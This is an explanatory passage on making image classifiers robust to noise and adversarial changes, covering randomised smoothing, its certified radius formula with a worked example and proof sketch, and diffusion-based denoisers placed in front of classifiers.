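More recent work tries to avoid the loss on clean pictures. AutoAugment avoided it in the table above, but gave less protection against Gaussian noise. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) claims in its title to improve performance on clean pictures. "OOD" means pictures unlike those in the training set.

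### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also serve to protect a classifier from adversarial changes. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the classifier f on each, and returns the most frequent label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) writes the smoothed classifier g as

$$g(x)=\operatorname{argmax}_c\,P\left(f(x+N)=c\right),$$

where N is white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change shorter than

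$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the label that g returns. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the classifier returns "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "fox" for 5%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, so R = 0.125 × 2.93 ≈ 0.37. No change shorter than 0.37 can alter the label, even if an attacker chooses it. Changes a third as long misled the unprotected ResNet-50 on many photographs.

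The proof uses the fact that a flat boundary is the worst case. With two labels, f returns "cat" in some region of the space of pictures, and a noisy copy of the photograph lands there with probability p_A. Moving the photograph by a length r can lower this probability. Of all regions that start with the same p_A, the one that loses probability fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the photograph. For this region, the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This distance is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A, and it is a safe radius for a region of any shape because no region loses probability faster.

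The protected distance, 0.37 in the example, is short compared with the noise. White noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of 97 in a 224 by 224 photograph, about 260 times the protected distance, and the classifier has to recognise the cat despite it. An ordinary ImageNet classifier often can't, so smoothing usually needs either a denoiser or a classifier trained on noisy images. A higher σ allows a larger R but makes each noisy copy harder to label.

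The method is also slow, because a program has to estimate p_A from samples. If all 10,000 copies of a picture get the same label, p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits R to 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Certifying a larger distance at that noise level would take more copies of every picture.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses the same formula to measure an attack's strength, defined as the distance around an altered picture within which the smoothed classifier is certain to keep returning the wrong label. The distance also depends on the margin between the top two labels, and *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) notes that this is true of other smoothing methods too.

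### A denoiser in front of the classifier

A separate denoising program can clean up a picture before an existing classifier labels it, so the classifier needs no retraining. The crudest denoiser is a fixed filter that removes fine detail. In the table above, such a filter raised ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise by only four points and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by more than five. Yin and colleagues add that we shouldn't expect removing high frequencies to stop adversarial changes, because a search restricted to low frequencies would also find harmful changes.

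Diffusion models, the image generators that turn noise into pictures step by step, now provide much better denoisers. Researchers use them to make randomised smoothing work with ordinary classifiers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one to clean images before they reach BEiT, a large transformer that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Each extra denoising step introduces new random numbers, so the cleaned picture varies from run to run, and this variation systematically lowered accuracy on clean photographs. Voting over five cleaned versions instead of using one increased the certified accuracy but, surprisingly, lowered the clean accuracy further.

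A cleaned picture also differs slightly from an original photograph, and a classifier trained only on originals may handle it less well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch. It also compares methods on handwritten digits, an easy task, at σ = 0.25, by the share of test digits that get the right label with a certified distance of at least 0.75. Basic randomised smoothing reached 69.0%. A diffusion denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier reached 90.2% without retraining the classifier, while SmoothMix, which trains the classifier for smoothing, reached 96.9%.

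A model can also be trained to denoise. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* trains LLaVA to denoise its internal representation of the picture. On the GQA questions, the trained model's score fell 3.1 points, from 63.5 on clean pictures to 60.4 under noise at severity 5, while the original model's score fell 4.5 points.
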